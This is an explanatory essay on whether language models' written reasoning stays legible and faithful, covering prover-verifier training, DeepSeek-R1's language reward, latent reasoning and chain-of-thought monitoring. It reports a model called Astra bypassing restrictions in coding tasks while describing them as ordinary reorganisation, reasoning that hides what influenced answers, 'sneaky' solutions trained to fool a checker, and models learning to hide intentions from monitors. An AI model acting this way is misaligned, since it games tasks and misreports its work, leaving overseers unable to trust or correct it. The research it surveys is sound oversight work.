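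The test measures only whether a description has the right effect on a model when put into a prompt. "Lack" does fairly well on this test, but a person who read it would learn nothing about short answers. The experiment did not give descriptions to people to see whether they could recognise or predict the behaviour, so it does not show whether the descriptions help people.

Most of the concepts, such as short or flattering answers, were also already familiar to people. The exception was a word for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than a reference answer, which is a machine's standard rather than a human one. Gemma met that standard 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. The new word therefore let people ask for something they couldn't describe well, but that doesn't mean they understood it.

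### Models as teachers

People rarely learn a difficult concept from a definition alone. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model teach its users about itself. It would hold a long conversation, work out what the user knows and where she is confused, and offer explanations she hasn't asked for. In the paper's chess example, a talking version of AlphaZero detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play. It introduces one new concept at a time, with puzzles just beyond what she can solve alone.

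*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) takes a simple step in this direction with a chat assistant that chooses interpretability tools in response to ordinary questions and explains the results. This makes the tools easier to use, but the assistant is far from a teacher that keeps track of what a student has understood.

The proposal depends on the model being willing to teach and able to report what it does. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the need for willingness, and think direct inspection may be better for models that might deceive people, since a conversation can miss important behaviour. They also suggest combining the two methods by questioning a model while altering its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with changes it did not choose.

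The ability to explain its own workings may be the harder condition for a model to meet, even if it is honest. Claude said it had carried the 1 when it had done something else. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) finds that models have a limited set of internal representations that they can report and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. A model could teach people about those representations fairly directly, but to explain the automatic processing it would have to study itself with the same tools that researchers use.

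Kim and colleagues also admit that such teaching is hard to evaluate, because each conversation varies with the user. Asking users whether they feel they understand would not be enough, since a fluent but false explanation could satisfy them. In a better test, the user would predict, without the model's help, what the model will do when a researcher suppresses a particular feature. The researcher could then suppress the feature and check the prediction.

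## Whether models' written reasoning stays readable

A person can take hours to trace the activations behind a few words of a model's output. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and people can read it much faster than they can trace activations.

Writing down intermediate steps helps the model as well as the reader. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, but it can build on tokens it has already written. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two to get 408.

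Developers improve models' written reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If only the final answer counts towards the score, the reasoning can take any form that leads to correct answers. A person may then be unable to follow it because nothing rewarded the model for writing clearly. The remedy in that case is to change the model's training rather than give the reader more time, less text or more teaching. Developers can test this explanation by adding a reward for clarity. If the text becomes readable and the model stays just as capable, the ideas probably weren't what made it hard to follow.

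### Solutions trained only for correctness

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The model has to work out that the father is 45.

The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family by rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

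To measure legibility, meaning how easily a person can follow and check the text, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. The contractors reliably judged solutions from before the training. With later solutions they were slower and, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

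An adult can solve problems like the one about Shawna's father, so these errors don't show an intelligence gap. Some of them may reflect a speed gap, because a longer solution is harder to read in 45 seconds. More time would probably have helped readers less when the text had stopped making sense.

### Training against a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded the model for solutions that a much smaller model could check. They called the large model the prover and the small one the verifier. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round had three steps:

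1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly.
3. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again.

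The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one stated that 5 × 9 is 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in it was correct, so a reader had to go back to the question to find the mistake.

The contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as the model's training went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those it wrote before training, and the model solved many more problems. But it gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax.

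Text written for a small model also suited people, which is encouraging because no human judgement of clarity entered the training. However, training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and it produced weak provers that wrote poorly. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they tuned these versions badly, but the result is still a reason to doubt that an equally capable AI reviewer would keep a model's text readable for people.

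The tax may also be smaller than it looks, because one text had to serve as both the model's rough work and its explanation. People often solve a problem in messy notes and then write it up. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes a similar split, in which one model is trained only for correctness and a second "translator" model turns its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check.

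### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar problem. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between two markers. The developers put no other limits on the reasoning, because they suspected human patterns of thought might hold the model back. During training, the model's success rate on a mathematics contest for high school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

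For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a reward for staying in one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

If the target is English and 30 of 200 words are Chinese, the reward is 170 / 200, or 0.85.

To test the effect of the language reward, the developers trained a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model both with and without it. Language mixing increased as training continued without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward had little effect on the model's mathematics scores and slightly lowered its coding scores.

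That is a small loss, but the reward measures only which language the words belong to, so English nonsense would earn the full reward. Mixing languages also makes text only mildly unreadable, because someone who knows both languages can follow it and anyone else can have it translated. The Chinese words create a knowledge gap for a reader who knows only English.

### A disputed measurement of illegible reasoning

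Unreadable text can also come from a technical fault. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined models including R1, R1-Zero and at least one Qwen model. R1 attempted 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored its reasoning, with higher scores meaning less legible text. R1 averaged 4.30, and 29.4% of its attempts scored above 7. Some passages were gibberish, such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts".

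nostalgebraist's *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* argues that the cause was a badly configured copy of the model. R1 is free to download, so many companies run their own copies. Using Jose's code with another company's copy, nostalgebraist found an average score of about 2.3 and no score above 5. The second copy also gave fewer wrong answers (28.8% against 40.3%).

The illegible text doesn't seem to have given R1 an advantage. Of the 60 least legible attempts in the original data, 42 ended in a wrong answer. Hard questions might produce both bad writing and wrong answers, but they can't be the whole explanation, because on the questions with the least legible reasoning, the original copy was wrong 78% of the time and the other copy only 48%.

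Jose agreed that faulty setups had contaminated the results, and added that GPT-4o had also marked down some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. In a separate test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose had found little overall relation between legibility and correctness. Jose still thinks models get some use out of illegible text. The rerun did not test the possibility that such text is better than no reasoning but worse than clear reasoning.

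A bad setup doesn't explain every case of unreadable reasoning. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1 usually writes fluently even on hard questions, while OpenAI's older model o3 starts with odd but readable phrasing and then drifts into strings like "vantage parted illusions".

### Reasoning without words

Other methods remove the text altogether, so a reader doesn't have even gibberish to examine. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, Coconut.

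Before writing a token, a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Normally, it uses this list to choose one token, which becomes its next input. The Coconut method instead feeds the hidden state directly back into the model. The model can repeat this several times before it writes anything.

A hidden state can hold much more than a token. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most about 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. A model may use only a little of that space, but when it reasons in hidden states, it doesn't have to choose one word at each step. In a maze, for example, a model reasoning in writing has to name one exit to try first, whereas a hidden state can represent several at once. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut beat written reasoning on some logic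 problems that require a lot of search.

A person who looked at Coconut's intermediate steps would see only thousands of unlabelled numbers. The methods for translating activations into sentences might recover part of their meaning, but the reader would then depend on the translation. CODI, a method related to Coconut, may keep more of the structure of written reasoning. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), CODI trains a model to reason in hidden states that match, at certain steps, those of a model that writes out its reasoning. That study tested Coconut and CODI only on small models of at most four billion parameters.

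Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which passes a hidden state through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes a token. According to Fortune, part of Astra's reasoning therefore isn't in natural language. OpenAI researchers called the alarm about this excessive and said they had limited how much the model uses the technique.

Recurrent depth is less drastic than Coconut, because the model still writes tokens. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that repeated layers add hidden calculation just as ordinary layers do. A model with repeated layers may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model. Davies and Bearman write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) that nobody has confirmed fully hidden reasoning in any leading model.

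### How readable current models are

Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They recommend that companies score legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using an AI grader whose scores researchers have checked against human ratings. Google DeepMind already reports a measure of this kind. The other two companies define and measure legibility differently, so their results can't be ranked.

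Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, but describes the model's reasoning as still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Anthropic has raised similar concerns about monitoring its most powerful models. OpenAI recently published examples of misbehaving agents' reasoning alongside "plain-language interpretations", presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

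The most detailed account is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In its tests, Astra did a task and a second model, the monitor, read Astra's reasoning and answered a question about what it had done. The monitor's score combines two rates:

score = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that always raises the alarm scores 0.

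Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because text was missing. Astra wrote shorter reasoning, left it empty or nearly empty more often, and tended to omit the evidence the monitors needed. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, much of the difference disappeared among the longer texts.

Wording was a smaller problem. In coding tasks that had no legitimate solution, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a restriction. Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code reorganisation. A programmer could easily read either description, but Astra's would be less likely to make her suspicious.

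OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, including some that required an immediate numerical answer and so left no room to write the working elsewhere. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

### Readable text that omits the real reasons

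A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the calculation that produced the answer. It can be perfectly legible without being faithful. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this can happen, each with its own test.

| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Add a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
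| Writing the text helps the model calculate, but the words don't describe the calculation | Alter or remove parts of the text, and see whether the answer suffers as expected |
| The wording carries a hidden code | Paraphrase the text, and see whether the model does worse |

One of OpenAI's experiments on Astra, Health Queries: Patient Opinion, used the first kind of test. The researchers changed a medical question, apparently by adding a patient's view, and checked whether this affected the answers. Suppose a model recommends a scan in 50 of 100 attempts without the patient's opinion and in 80 of 100 with it. The opinion has changed about 30 answers, but if all 80 chains of thought give only medical reasons, a reader can't tell which ones.

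Astra's results followed this pattern. The added material shifted its answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that looked independent of that material. Even when the texts were longer, the influence was harder for the monitor to detect in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's, so length alone wasn't the problem. Yet Astra acknowledged the added material in its final answers more often than Sol did, so someone who read only the reasoning could miss an influence that the answer disclosed.

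Faithfulness doesn't always decline as models improve. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, but less of it in more powerful models. No company publishes results for all three kinds of test, so an improvement on one measure could hide a decline on another.

### Greater ability or the wrong reward

The training reward explains garbled text better than greater ability does. Kirchner and colleagues started from the same model both times, and whether its text stayed readable depended on what they rewarded. The problems were also easy enough for the readers to solve themselves. DeepSeek's language reward kept a model writing in one language with little loss of ability. Gemini 4 Argon is far more capable than R1-Zero and still writes legibly, so ability alone doesn't make text unreadable. Google DeepMind may have used training that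 favours clear writing, but that would also support the reward explanation.

Ability probably matters more when text is missing. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives several reasons why the company can rely less on reading its models' reasoning. One is that the models have become much smarter without written reasoning. A model that can do a step internally has less need to write it down, but the missing step may still be simple. A student who learns to multiply 17 by 24 in her head will usually stop writing out the working unless the teacher gives marks for it, even though anyone could follow it.

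Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise certain content in a model's reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade the reasoning at all. Pachocki says the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from users, mainly to protect it from this kind of training pressure. Leaving the reasoning ungraded may help to keep it faithful, but it also means that the model gets no direct reward for keeping it readable.

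A separate translator could reduce this conflict, because developers would reward the translation and leave the original reasoning alone. The translation might still be clear but unfaithful, so people would need to test it too. The results from school mathematics also may not extend far, because Kirchner and colleagues' readers already understood every idea in the solutions they checked. To look for an intelligence gap, researchers would have to train a model to explain solutions to research problems and give specialists unlimited time to study them.
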